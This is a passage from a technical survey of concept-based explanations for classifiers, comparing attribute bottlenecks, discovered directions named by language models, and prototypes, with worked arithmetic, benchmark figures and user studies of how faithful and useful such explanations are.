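| DINOv3, a newer image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Class accuracy with the trained layer was almost perfect in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. Grounding DINO's concept accuracy is also misleading because, as on CUB, most attributes are absent from any one picture. With the fixed rule, its model barely beat guessing, which would be right 2.8 per cent of the time.

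The problem is smaller for birds than these figures suggest. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar look of shapes on a white background.

One proposed method ranks labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's embedding. Grounding DINO ranks first because it has the lowest average correlation (0.14, against 0.15 and 0.16 for the others), although its model did worst with the fixed rule. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but a developer also needs to know how large they are.

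The direction of the weight vectors was no better as a test. The model with randomly wrong labels had a concept accuracy of 98 per cent, even though its weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to those fitted on true labels. Accurate vectors can point in very different directions, as Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiments had shown for probes.

### Random words and random directions

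Condition 3 is that the model's output depends on the score in the way the explanation shows. The model meets this condition arithmetically, because its final layer adds up weighted phrase scores, but the content of the phrases may or may not affect the prediction.

Earlier methods had improved CLIP's predictions by adding generated descriptions to the class name, as in "a black-footed albatross, which has a hooked beak". In 2023, Roth and colleagues introduced WaffleCLIP, which replaced the descriptions with random words or strings of characters and averaged the scores over many such texts. On average, it classified images about as well. But every text still contained the class name, so the experiment shows only that the descriptions added little to the name. LaBo deletes the class names and relies on the descriptions.

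A stronger objection applies to any bottleneck with many concepts. Take the invented network whose embedding has one coordinate z₁ for hooked beaks and one coordinate z₂ for open water, and whose albatross score is 3z₂. Choose two arbitrary directions and call their scores "dark wings" and "long tail":

c₁ = z₁ + 2z₂
c₂ = 3z₁ + z₂.

A final layer with weights of 1.8 and −0.6 recovers the original class score exactly:

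1.8c₁ − 0.6c₂ = 1.8z₁ + 3.6z₂ − 1.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ = 3z₂.

The explanation would list wings and a tail, but those names would be unrelated to their scores, and the model would still use only the water.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng, who introduced VLG-CBM in 2024, proved that the expected error from random directions falls to zero as their number approaches the length of the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that fewer directions can be enough. If a network's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates but vary along only 200 independent directions, a linear layer can recover the original class scores from 200 random concepts. A bottleneck with ten phrases for each of CUB's 200 species would already have 2,000 concepts.

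Their experiments confirm this on CUB, the shape pictures and two datasets of everyday objects. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts, including Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random directions.

As with Baniecki and Biecek's car parts, high accuracy is weak evidence that the phrases describe what a model uses, but the phrases in a particular model may still be meaningful. LaBo's lead with one training photograph per class suggests that its phrases carry information, since random directions contain no information about bird species. That information could, however, be about the species as a whole rather than the feature a phrase describes, such as the beak.

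### Limiting the number of phrases per class

Recovering the embedding takes many concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). The NEC is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. If the albatross has four such weights and the gull has six, the NEC is five. In the example with two arbitrary directions, a limit of one concept would prevent the final layer from recovering z₂, because neither c₁ nor c₂ alone determines it.

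Accuracy at an NEC of 5 has become a common measure. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report an average of 71.1 per cent on four benchmarks for their model, 2.5 points above VLG-CBM, the best of the earlier models.

When each class can use only a few concepts, named phrases give higher accuracy than a network's own unnamed coordinates. Du and colleagues compared Label-free CBM with a ResNet-50 that used its unnamed coordinates, with both models limited to about 30 weights per class in the final layer. On ImageNet, Label-free CBM reached 66.0 per cent and the ResNet-50 reached 57.0. On CUB, a dataset of bird images, the gap was smaller, at 56.9 against 53.3 per cent. Without the limit, the ResNet-50 reached 73.1 per cent on ImageNet and 71.0 on CUB, so keeping explanations short lowers accuracy considerably on the bird images.

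The limit makes explanations easier to read and rules out one way to bypass the phrases, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining scores measure what their phrases describe. The Label-free CBM that used about 12 attributes per photograph was still wrong about ten of them. When only five phrases are allowed, training can also favour those whose scores act as species detectors, because they help most.

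Shi and colleagues remove the linear layer. Their model turns the photograph into one list of concept scores and the class name into another, multiplies the matching entries, and adds up the largest products. For photograph scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 and name scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.72, 0.30 and 0.04, and the two largest add up to 1.02. The model then divides this sum by the lengths of both lists. Users can add a new class by typing its name, but the model is about 10 points less accurate than CLIP on datasets it wasn't trained for.

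This prevents a separate layer from assigning arbitrary weights to the concepts. But training adjusts both lists to improve the class predictions as well as to match the concepts, so the lists could still end up encoding information that isn't in the phrases.

### Asking for a box or an answer

Another remedy is to require visible evidence for a phrase. VLG-CBM gives each training photograph and a list of phrases to Grounding DINO, which draws a box around each match and gives the box a confidence score. A phrase gets the label 1 if at least one of its boxes scores above a threshold, such as 0.3, and 0 otherwise. VLG-CBM then trains its concept scores on these labels. It can also add the cropped boxes to the training data, so that the network learns to recognise a beak without the sea around it.

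Bounding boxes filter out many phrases that no photograph can show, and they let a developer check where the detector located each concept. But a box around a beak doesn't prove that the detector distinguishes hooked beaks from straight ones.

Labels can also be wrong because of how a developer queries the detector. Shi and colleagues check each photograph only for the phrases that the language model generated for its class. If the model generated "hooked beak" for the albatross but not for the gull, every gull gets the label 0 for this phrase, whatever its beak looks like. The labels then depend on the species, much like CUB's majority-vote labels, and a network can learn them by recognising the species. Checking every photograph for every phrase would avoid this but require more detector queries.

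Newer multimodal models can answer questions about an image, so a developer can label concepts more directly by asking, for example, whether a photograph shows a hooked beak. The developer requests a yes-or-no answer and uses the probability of "yes" as the concept label. A question is more precise than a caption because it can specify that the beak must be visible.

These models can still infer the answer from the species, or report something that isn't there. Panousis and Marcos leave these models for future work, citing a 2026 benchmark in which they did worse than models like CLIP on fine-grained image tasks. Panousis and Marcos also expect them to improve, so the error rates measured for CLIP may be a poor guide to the best annotators available now. A developer can check any of these annotators with a few hundred labelled photographs, including albatrosses with hidden beaks and other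 birds with hooked beaks.

### When the input is also text

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to text classifiers in 2025 with concept bottleneck large language models. A language model again writes the concepts, such as "slow service" for negative restaurant reviews and "generous portions" for positive ones. Both the review and the concept are text, so an ordinary text-embedding model can compare them without a shared space with images. The concept score is the dot product of the two embeddings. Training then fits a layer of the classifier's language model to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from the reproduced scores.

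Matching phrases to text, such as reviews, removes some of the difficulties with photographs. A phrase no longer has to describe something visible, and anyone can read a review to check whether it complains about slow service. However, the similarity score can still be high when the review says the opposite. "The service was never slow" shares most of its words with a complaint, so its embedding may be close to that of one.

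Sun and colleagues also correct the scores before training. They set a score to 0 if it is negative or if the language model wrote the concept for a class other than the review's. This removes some obvious errors and improves accuracy, but it ties the concepts to the classes. For example, a customer may praise the food, complain about slow service and still leave a positive review. The correction sets this review's score for "slow service" to 0 because the phrase belongs to the negative class. The network therefore learns a score that partly means "slow service in a negative review". Mixed reviews like this one are a good test, because a score that tracks slow service should be high here even though the review is positive overall.

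## Methods that combine two kinds

Some recent methods combine two kinds of concept so that one makes up for a weakness of the other. For example, a method can add a phrase to name a direction in the latent space, or a prototype to illustrate a named attribute. Combining them also introduces an error that neither kind has alone, because the phrase may not match the direction, or the prototype may not match the attribute.

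### Naming a direction with the nearest word

Discovered directions are weakest on condition 1, which requires that a person can tell which property the concept stands for. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) automated the naming. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large set of web images. The autoencoder's dictionary entries lie in the space that CLIP also uses for text, so they can be compared directly with words. Rao and colleagues embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words and named each entry d after the word w with the highest cos(d, CLIP(w)).

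DN-CBM then fits a linear classifier to the codes, with a penalty that favours zero weights. It needs no attribute labels or task-specific phrases. The same named bottleneck was used for four datasets, with a new classifier for each.

Some of the names fit well. The entry named "asleep", for example, was most active for sleeping animals of different species in several datasets. In a user study, people judged whether an entry's top images had something in common and whether the name described what they shared. Rao and colleagues found that the entries closest to their assigned word had the most consistent images and the most accurate names.

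DN-CBM names each entry after the nearest word, even when that word is a poor match. It predicted the wrong species for a photograph of a great grey shrike, and its five strongest reasons were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". Requiring a minimum similarity would leave poorly matched entries unnamed, which would be less misleading. Single words are also too coarse for birds, since an entry for hooked beaks could be named "beak" or "hook" but not both.

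### From top images to a phrase

The shrike example comes from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). (A different De Santis led the work on LCBM.) Its method and the one in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) both name each direction using the images that activate it.

Gong and colleagues' method, PCBM-ReD, has five steps:

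1. Fit a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image embeddings and collect the 20 photographs that activate each direction most.
2. Have a multimodal model describe each photograph, and have a language model turn the 20 descriptions into ten candidate phrases.
3. Have the language model rate each phrase from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful it is, and discard those rated 6 or lower.
4. Select the phrases whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings.
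5. Approximate each image embedding by a weighted sum of the selected text embeddings, and fit a linear classifier to that sum.

In step 5, the weight of a phrase in the sum is its concept score. Suppose the embedding of the albatross photograph is roughly 0.6 times the embedding of "hooked beak" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dark wings", and the classifier gives these two phrase embeddings albatross scores of 4 and 2. The class score is then about 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3. This calculation doesn't use the original direction, which served only to suggest the phrase.

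M-CBM, a method by De Santis and colleagues, works with any image classifier, not only CLIP. To name each direction, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Five of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, so a good name has to capture what sets the active ones apart.

De Santis and colleagues call the resulting name "only a hypothesis" about the direction. They therefore have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept for the named property and train a new concept layer on these labels. This helps with condition 2, since the score now follows GPT-4.1's labels for that property. But if the name was wrong, the new model uses a different property from the one the original network learned.

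The highlighting can cause naming errors. For some directions in a skin lesion classifier, the highlighted region was the skin around a mole, and GPT-4.1 produced names about skin tone. The names also depend on the model that writes them. InternVL3.5, an open-source model, wrote more generic phrases, so more of them were near-duplicates, and merging these left 195 concepts for CUB instead of 278.

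To compare models, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts are needed to cover 95 per cent of the total contributions to a class score, ignoring their signs. For the shrike, M-CBM's main contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", then 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23. These total 8.52, 95 per cent of which is 8.09. The top three total only 7.99, so the count is four.

With an average concept count of five, M-CBM correctly identified 73.7 per cent of the birds in CUB, compared with 76.7 per cent for the original network, 58.1 per cent for Label-free CBM and 48.1 per cent for the better of two DN-CBMs. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to the underlying network.

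De Santis and colleagues tested how much concept names contribute by replacing them with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. The real names gave better accuracy when each prediction used three to five concepts, but the random ones did about as well with ten or more.

### Comparing sources of phrases

Gong and colleagues tested whether taking the phrases from discovered directions helps. They compared these phrases with ones that a language model wrote from its general knowledge of the classes and with a core list of concepts from WordNet, using the same preprocessing and selection for all three. The phrases from discovered directions had the highest average accuracy across CUB and two datasets of small everyday images.

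Accuracy rose with the number of phrases in the bottleneck and levelled off at about 300, though 50 were enough for a reasonable result. Phrases discovered in one image encoder worked less well with another. This suggests that discovery picks up something specific to the encoder, which a language model writing phrases from class names can't do.

People also preferred the discovered phrases on most datasets. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers whether the phrases described visible features, fitted the image and had a causal link to the predicted class. They rated PCBM-ReD higher than LaBo overall but lower for food, where LaBo's phrases about ingredients were more accurate than descriptions of a dish's appearance. The volunteers saw only correct predictions and could not check what the model had used, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

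The accuracy results don't show that the scores track the phrases either. PCBM-ReD's implementation starts its search for the number of non-zero weights per image at 650, and CLIP's embeddings in the main experiments have only 768 coordinates. A weighted sum of that many phrases can reproduce almost any embedding. Without any labelled training images, PCBM-ReD averaged 69.73 per cent accuracy on 11 datasets and CLIP itself 69.69 per cent, which suggests that the reconstruction lost little. The example explanations list three phrases per image and omit hundreds of others.

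### A foliage cluster with the name "green bird"

Suppose an autoencoder finds a direction that responds to leaves. The concept is coherent, but many green birds live in trees, so they appear in most of the top images and a naming model mislabels the direction "green bird".

PCBM-ReD's prompts for CUB make this mistake likely. They instruct the multimodal model to identify the species and then summarise the bird's appearance, so the descriptions may never mention the leaves. The rating prompt also discourages phrases about the background. These instructions produce a tidy vocabulary, but they make it hard to tell from the explanation that a network relies on the background.

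An analyst might check the name against 100 labelled photographs:

| | Leaves | No leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Green bird | 40 | 5 |
| Other bird | 5 | 50 |

The direction is active in the 45 photographs with leaves. As a detector of green birds, it is correct in 40 + 50 = 90 cases and has an F1 score of 0.89, so the name seems to fit. An intruder test would not reveal the error either, because the top images look alike.

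However, the name is wrong for all ten photographs that have only one of the two properties, because the direction is active for the five other birds among leaves and inactive for the five green birds elsewhere. If such photographs are rare, the analyst can make them by editing. Recolouring the bird would leave the code unchanged, while replacing the leaves with sky would bring it close to 0. Klotz and colleagues' edited pairs work on the same principle.

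*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of test practical by reducing the number of concepts before naming them. The method trains an ordinary classifier as a teacher and builds a small bottleneck model that imitates it. Each round adds the direction that best accounts for the remaining differences between the two models' outputs. Suppose these differences are 2, 2 and 0 for three photographs. A direction with codes (1, 1, 0) scores (2 + 2) / √2 ≈ 2.83, and one with codes (1, 0, 0) scores 2 / 1 = 2, so the method adds the first.

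On three of six image datasets, the bottleneck reached 90 per cent of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. An automated agent can then propose names for the concepts and test them on edited images. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and say that verifying the agent's work remains an open problem. A correct name would make the dependence on leaves visible but would not remove it, because a bottleneck that imitates a teacher also copies the teacher's shortcuts.

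The damage from a wrong concept name depends on the method. In DN-CBM, a score that measures leaves would still measure leaves if it were named "green bird". A user who sees a green bird on sand and raises that score by hand would actually raise the classifier's input for leaves.

In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 would label images for green birds. The new score might then follow the bird's colour, and the user would never learn that the original network relied on leaves. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the phrase naming the attribute. They replaced five of the 25 reference images for an attribute with images of a second attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the first attribute as present in 23.2 per cent of images showing the second, against 19.8 per cent of images showing neither, a difference that was not significant. Relying on the phrase protects the labels from stray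 reference images, but it also means that a wrong phrase is likely to override the images that could have corrected it.

### Attributes with pictures

A human-defined attribute, by contrast, has a clear name but may fail condition 2, because an ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't show which visual evidence produced the score. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) adds that evidence as prototypes.

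Their model, PGCM, first cuts the image into parts with a segmentation network. It compares each part with a set of stored prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities. Each prototype has a picture and a list of attributes, and the part inherits the attributes of the prototypes it resembles. If a part has similarities of 3 and 1 to two prototypes, their probabilities are

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and e¹ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.12.

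If only the more similar prototype has a hooked beak, the attribute gets a score of 0.88. The model rounds this score to 1 before predicting the class, which also limits leakage.

Users can inspect the whole table of pictures and attributes. Each attribute in effect means "looks like one of these pictures". PGCM turns each prototype's embedding into a picture and computes a new embedding from that picture, to keep the prototype from storing anything the picture doesn't contain. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. A prototype's picture can still contain details that people miss, such as the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

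To test whether such a table helps to correct errors, Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCM on pairs of coloured handwritten digits after changing the labels of 30 per cent of the 3s to 1 and 30 per cent of the 4s to 8. Some prototypes then showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent.

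This shows that a correction works once someone has found the faulty entry. Colamonaco and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear how reliably people would find such entries. Anyone can see that a picture of a 3 should not have the label 1, but judging whether a beak counts as hooked takes more skill.

On CUB, PGCM's concept accuracy was 90.0 per cent and its species accuracy 63.4 per cent, almost the same as an ordinary bottleneck's (89.9 and 63.6). But on this dataset the researchers skipped the segmentation and treated each photograph as a single part, with 350 prototypes for 200 species. A user who asks why the model found a hooked beak would therefore see a picture of a whole albatross. The user could confirm from it that such birds have hooked beaks, but not that the model looked at the beak.

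On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, concept accuracy was somewhat lower than for the ordinary bottleneck, at 78.5 against 81.3 per cent.

Prototypes also let a user's correction to one attribute change others. If the user marks "hooked beak" as present, the model can rule out all prototypes without one, which may also correct its predictions for the wings and throat. A mistaken correction can spread in the same way. Using prototypes this way made corrections more effective on CUB, where attributes strongly depend on each other, but changing one attribute at a time worked better on the faces.

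### Attributes with unnamed units

When the list of attributes is too short, a bottleneck loses accuracy or leaks. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, added unlabelled units for the missing information. Their model, CBM-AUC, computes a class score as

θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … ,

where the c's include both named and unnamed concepts, and a further network computes the weights θ from the image. The table shows the results on CUB:

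| Model | Named units | Unnamed units | Species error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 112 | 0 | 19.9% |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 18.3% |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 17.7% |
| Unnamed units only | 0 | 256 | 19.1% |

Most of the improvement came with just 16 unnamed units. The error of the named scores fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.028. But CBM-AUC's weights also change with the image, unlike those of the ordinary bottleneck, so the units may not account for all of the improvement.

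The changing weights are a problem for condition 3, that the output depends on the score in the way the explanation shows. Suppose "hooked beak" has a score of 0.9 in a photograph of an albatross and in one of a gull. If its weight for the albatross class is 5 in the first photograph and −5 in the second, its contributions are 4.5 and −4.5. The network has distinguished the birds through the weight, yet the beak appears in the explanation both times. Sawada and Nakamura add a penalty that keeps the weights stable under small changes, but the difference between an albatross and a gull is larger than that.

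The unnamed units can also encode information that the attributes already cover. During training, a small extra network receives the unnamed scores and an embedding, and predicts whether both came from the same image. This trains the units to describe the image in general, including details such as a bird's beak and throat, so they can make corrections to the attributes less effective, just as a side channel does.

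The residual version of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further. As Gong and colleagues describe it, a residual connection leads from the image's embedding to the prediction. If that connection is linear, the class score has the form

(weighted sum of the concept scores) + r · h(x).

This recovers accuracy because the model can reproduce the original classifier. If the weights of all the concepts were 0 and r contained the original classifier's weights, the model would be identical to the original classifier and the concepts would be unused.

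A less extreme case can mislead a user more. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1.5 to the albatross score and 1.0 to the gull score, while the residual contributes 0.2 and 2.5. The totals are 1.7 and 3.5, so the model predicts a gull, although the albatross scores higher on the named concepts alone. Even if the user corrected an attribute and this doubled the albatross's 1.5, its total would be only 3.2 and the model would still predict a gull.

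Colamonaco and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this happens in practice. On CelebA, a model with a residual had lower concept accuracy than the ordinary bottleneck (76.8 against 81.3 per cent) but slightly higher task accuracy (84.8 against 84.0 per cent). Correcting the residual model's concepts had only a limited effect on its predictions.

A developer can fit the named part first and then fit the residual only to what is left. This gives the attributes priority but doesn't limit the residual's size, so an explanation should report the residual's contribution alongside the others. The developer can also replace r · h(x) with its average over all images and measure how far accuracy falls, since a large drop means the model was relying on the residual rather than the named concepts.

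### Prototypes with captions

A prototype shows a patch but does not indicate which of its properties matters, so it can fail condition 1. Align2Concept (Wang et al., 2024) aligns visual prototypes with textual concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues object that prototypes in such models have no explicit image representation, which makes it impossible to verify what a concept means. This is slightly overstated, since a user could still look at the closest training patches, but the objection applies to any caption that is hard to compare with the prototype.

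PGCM can serve as a newer version of the same idea. Colamonaco and colleagues note that its attribute labels can come from an image-and-text model instead of people. Each prototype then has both a picture and phrases assigned by the model.

There is some evidence that a phrase and example images together convey a concept more clearly than the phrase alone. When GPT-4.1 labelled images for 293 of CUB's attributes, its labels matched the human ones 65.9 per cent of the time when it was given only the phrase and 69.5 per cent when it was also given 25 example images. De Santis and colleagues suggest that examples matter most for phrases like "long tail", which doesn't specify a length. They also warn that CUB's noisy labels limit the agreement any annotator could reach.

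A caption can describe the patch correctly and still give the wrong reason for the match. Baniecki and Biecek's match between an auklet's eye and a headlight suggests that a prototype captioned "a bird's eye" might respond to anything round and shiny. To test the caption, an analyst could compare the prototype with dull eyes and with shiny objects that aren't eyes. If a wet pebble scores 3.1 out of 4 and a dull eye scores 0.8, the caption should be "round and shiny".

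## Experiments and user studies that compare the kinds

Most experiments on concept-based explanations test a single kind of concept. The studies that compare kinds differ in what they measure. Some record which explanation people like, while others test whether people can predict the model's output from the explanation, whether they notice the model's errors, or whether correcting a concept improves the prediction. A kind that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

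### Robots with known concepts

In datasets of bird photographs, nobody knows exactly which properties determine the species label or how many attribute labels are wrong. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using robots drawn by a program. The program can combine nine body parts into 7,680 different robots, each either a "Glorp" or a "Drent".

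The program assigns the type with a points system. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is

σ(4.2 × (points − 16.5)).

A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features has 18 points and a probability of σ(4.2 × 1.5) = 0.998 of being a Glorp. If it also had knees, it would have 15 points and a probability of 0.002. Knees add little to the total but can still decide a close case. They are also hard to see in the 32 × 32 pixel pictures that the models received, and the models recognised them no better than chance.

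The researchers trained concept models on five lists of concepts:

- True concepts: the seven yes-or-no properties in the points system other than elbows, which the researchers left out.
- Discovered concepts: what annotators would list after looking at the training robots. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but only six of the ten appear in training. This list therefore has six separate foot shapes instead of "pointy feet", which makes 12 concepts.
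- CLIP-labelled concepts: the same 12 concepts, with labels from CLIP instead of the true ones.
- Model-written concepts: 12 concepts that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro chose.
- CLIP words: 12 single words that CLIP ranked highest.

Here "discovered" does not mean found by searching a network's latent space, as it does in work on clusters and directions. All five lists contain named concepts, so the experiment compares human-defined attributes with increasingly automated substitutes and leaves out clusters and prototypes.

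The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the first two lists and of Label-free CBM on the other three. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88 per cent. For the last three columns, the researchers picked the robots for which a correction seemed likely to change the prediction. They replaced all the concept values for these robots with the true values, the answers of a simulated expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, or the answers of a language model given the picture.

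| Concepts | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| CLIP-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Model-written | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| CLIP words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

Perfect corrections lifted the bottleneck 4 points above the ordinary network when it used the true concepts, but left it about 2 points below when it used the discovered ones. The gap arose because 40 per cent of the test robots had a foot shape that did not occur in training. For these robots, all six discovered foot concepts were correctly "absent", so the model could not represent whether the feet were pointy. After perfect corrections, it classified 77 per cent of them correctly and 92 per cent of the others, compared with 91 and 93 per cent when it used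 the true concepts. The broad attribute "pointy feet" worked better than six precise ones because it also applied to shapes missing from the training data.

Accuracy without corrections can hide these differences. Concept embedding models, which pass vectors instead of single scores to the class layer, reached between 83.8 and 85.8 per cent accuracy on all five lists, so a developer who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the choice of concepts hardly matters.

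In another version of the task, 87.5 per cent of the robots were Glorps, so always answering "Glorp" would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Before any corrections, Label-free CBM with the model-written concepts matched that accuracy, while the CBM with the true concepts was right 83.9 per cent of the time. Perfect corrections raised the accuracy of the CBM with the true concepts to 97.3 per cent and lowered that of Label-free CBM to 57.6 per cent.

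### Why a correction can make the prediction worse

To find out why replacing wrong concept values with true ones lowered accuracy, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept scores to "present" or "absent" and entered the results as though a user had supplied them, so no concept switched between the two. With the model-written concepts, accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 7.8 points, exactly as much as with the true values. With the CLIP-labelled concepts, it fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values.

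So most of the damage comes from replacing the score at all. Label-free CBM's class layer uses graded scores, and a correction overwrites a score with a fixed high or low value. This deletes any extra class information that had leaked into the score, so even a true value can hurt. The CBM with the true concepts lost nothing in this test because its class layer had learned from yes-or-no labels.

Developers could use the same test, which needs no concept labels, on their own models. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

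Corrections can also fail because the person or program making them is wrong. The simulated expert and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both answered about 80 per cent of the questions on the first two lists correctly. Yet the expert's corrections brought 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, whereas the language model was only guessing about the knees, which needed correcting most often.

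The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees. With the true concepts and at most one correction per robot, the expert had reached 88.6 per cent and the language model 83.9. After the swap, the expert reached 84.0 and the language model 88.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, so newer models may well detect the knees. The result is still a reason not to judge an annotator by average accuracy.

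More corrections are not always better either. The expert's 88.6 per cent fell to 86.0 when he replaced all the concepts instead of one. The model probably already recognised the clearly visible parts more reliably than an expert who is wrong one time in five.

The pattern also appeared on real images, where the researchers compared a CBM trained on human labels with Label-free CBM.

| Dataset and labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
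|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians' labels | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species, human labels | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species, CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The skin-lesion images come from Derm7pt, a dataset with seven concepts that clinicians use. With CLIP's labels, accuracy on Derm7pt was lowest, at about 60 per cent, when the researchers corrected up to two or up to five concepts per image. The bird images come from CUB, and the figures for them come from a single training run.

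If nobody is going to correct the bird model, the version with CLIP's labels is the better choice, because it is far more accurate than the version with human labels, even after that one is corrected. Part of the gap is due to noise in CUB's labels for individual photographs, which the researchers used without the usual majority vote. Human labels are preferable if the bottleneck is there so that an expert can step in, because they made the corrections effective.

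### What users of a bird app prefer

The robot experiments had no human participants, and even the expert was simulated. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who develop it.

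Each participant saw three of Merlin's identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder could also make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. For each identification, the researchers showed four explanations:

- a heatmap over the photograph;
- training photographs that the model supposedly found similar;
- a list of named concepts with numerical weights, such as "long beak";
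- prototypes, with boxes that matched parts of the photograph to parts of other photographs.

Fourteen of the 20 participants chose the prototypes as their favourite. They liked that the explanation dealt with separate parts of the bird, as birders do when they teach each other, and that the boxes showed where to look. One participant appreciated that it "skips over the whole language issue". The complaints were mostly minor. Five people found the boxes cluttered or hard to see, and three found some prototypes ambiguous. One of those three had to compare the two pictures to work out which property they were supposed to share. Others pointed out that a match between feet is not interesting because feet distinguish very few species.

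Participants also liked the named concepts, for similar reasons. Some said they could check each concept separately and would distrust an identification that mentioned red feathers on a bird that had none. But "white body" and "long wings" were too general for birders, who talk about wing bars and rumps. The weights confused several people, including one who asked whether a weight of 1.7 was good.

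Ten participants found the heatmaps too coarse, since they mostly highlighted the whole bird. The similar photographs were easy to understand, but eight participants said the photographs gave little information, partly because they did not show which features had mattered.

Seven participants suggested combining prototypes with another form of explanation, and four of them wanted to add concepts. In a similar design by Kim and colleagues, the user would first see boxes on the photograph, and tapping one would open the matching prototype and a short phrase such as "white stripes across the folded wing". This would help with the ambiguity participants complained about, as long as the phrase gives the real reason for the match.

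However, all four explanations were mock-ups. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the explanations by hand, and they told the participants this. The prototypes were therefore as clear as the designers could make them. A trained network might have produced prototypes that showed patches of background, or matched parts that look nothing alike.

The mock-ups also provide unusually clear evidence that people's preference for an explanation does not indicate its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what the model's output depends on. None of the four explanations had any connection to how Merlin identified the birds, yet people still had strong preferences among them.

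Some participants noticed this problem. Two who were familiar with explainable AI asked whether the app would recognise concepts before it recognised the bird, or whether a separate system would add them afterwards. Another worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would teach beginners something false. This matters because fourteen participants wanted to learn to identify birds from the explanations, while seven mentioned using them to decide when to trust the app.

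### Recognising concepts and predicting the output

A better test of understanding is whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had little experience with machine learning. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted for each one. One group received ten example images for each class. The other three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts and ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph.

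Each concept explanation in this study was a weighted sum. In one example from the paper, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. A person who overlooks the coffee table and the sofa would overestimate the score by 2.8, which could change the answer. Participants saw the scores change as they ticked concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted |
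|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per class | not measured | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concept explanations were at best 5 points better than the example images, and they took longer. A difference this small between groups of about 30 people could easily be due to chance, because individual results had standard deviations between 22 and 30 points.

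A poor match between the explanations and the model can't account for the errors either, because the researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, given the true concepts, produced the model's actual output. Someone who recognised every concept would have been right every time, so the shortfall of about 35 percentage points comes from errors in recognising objects. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

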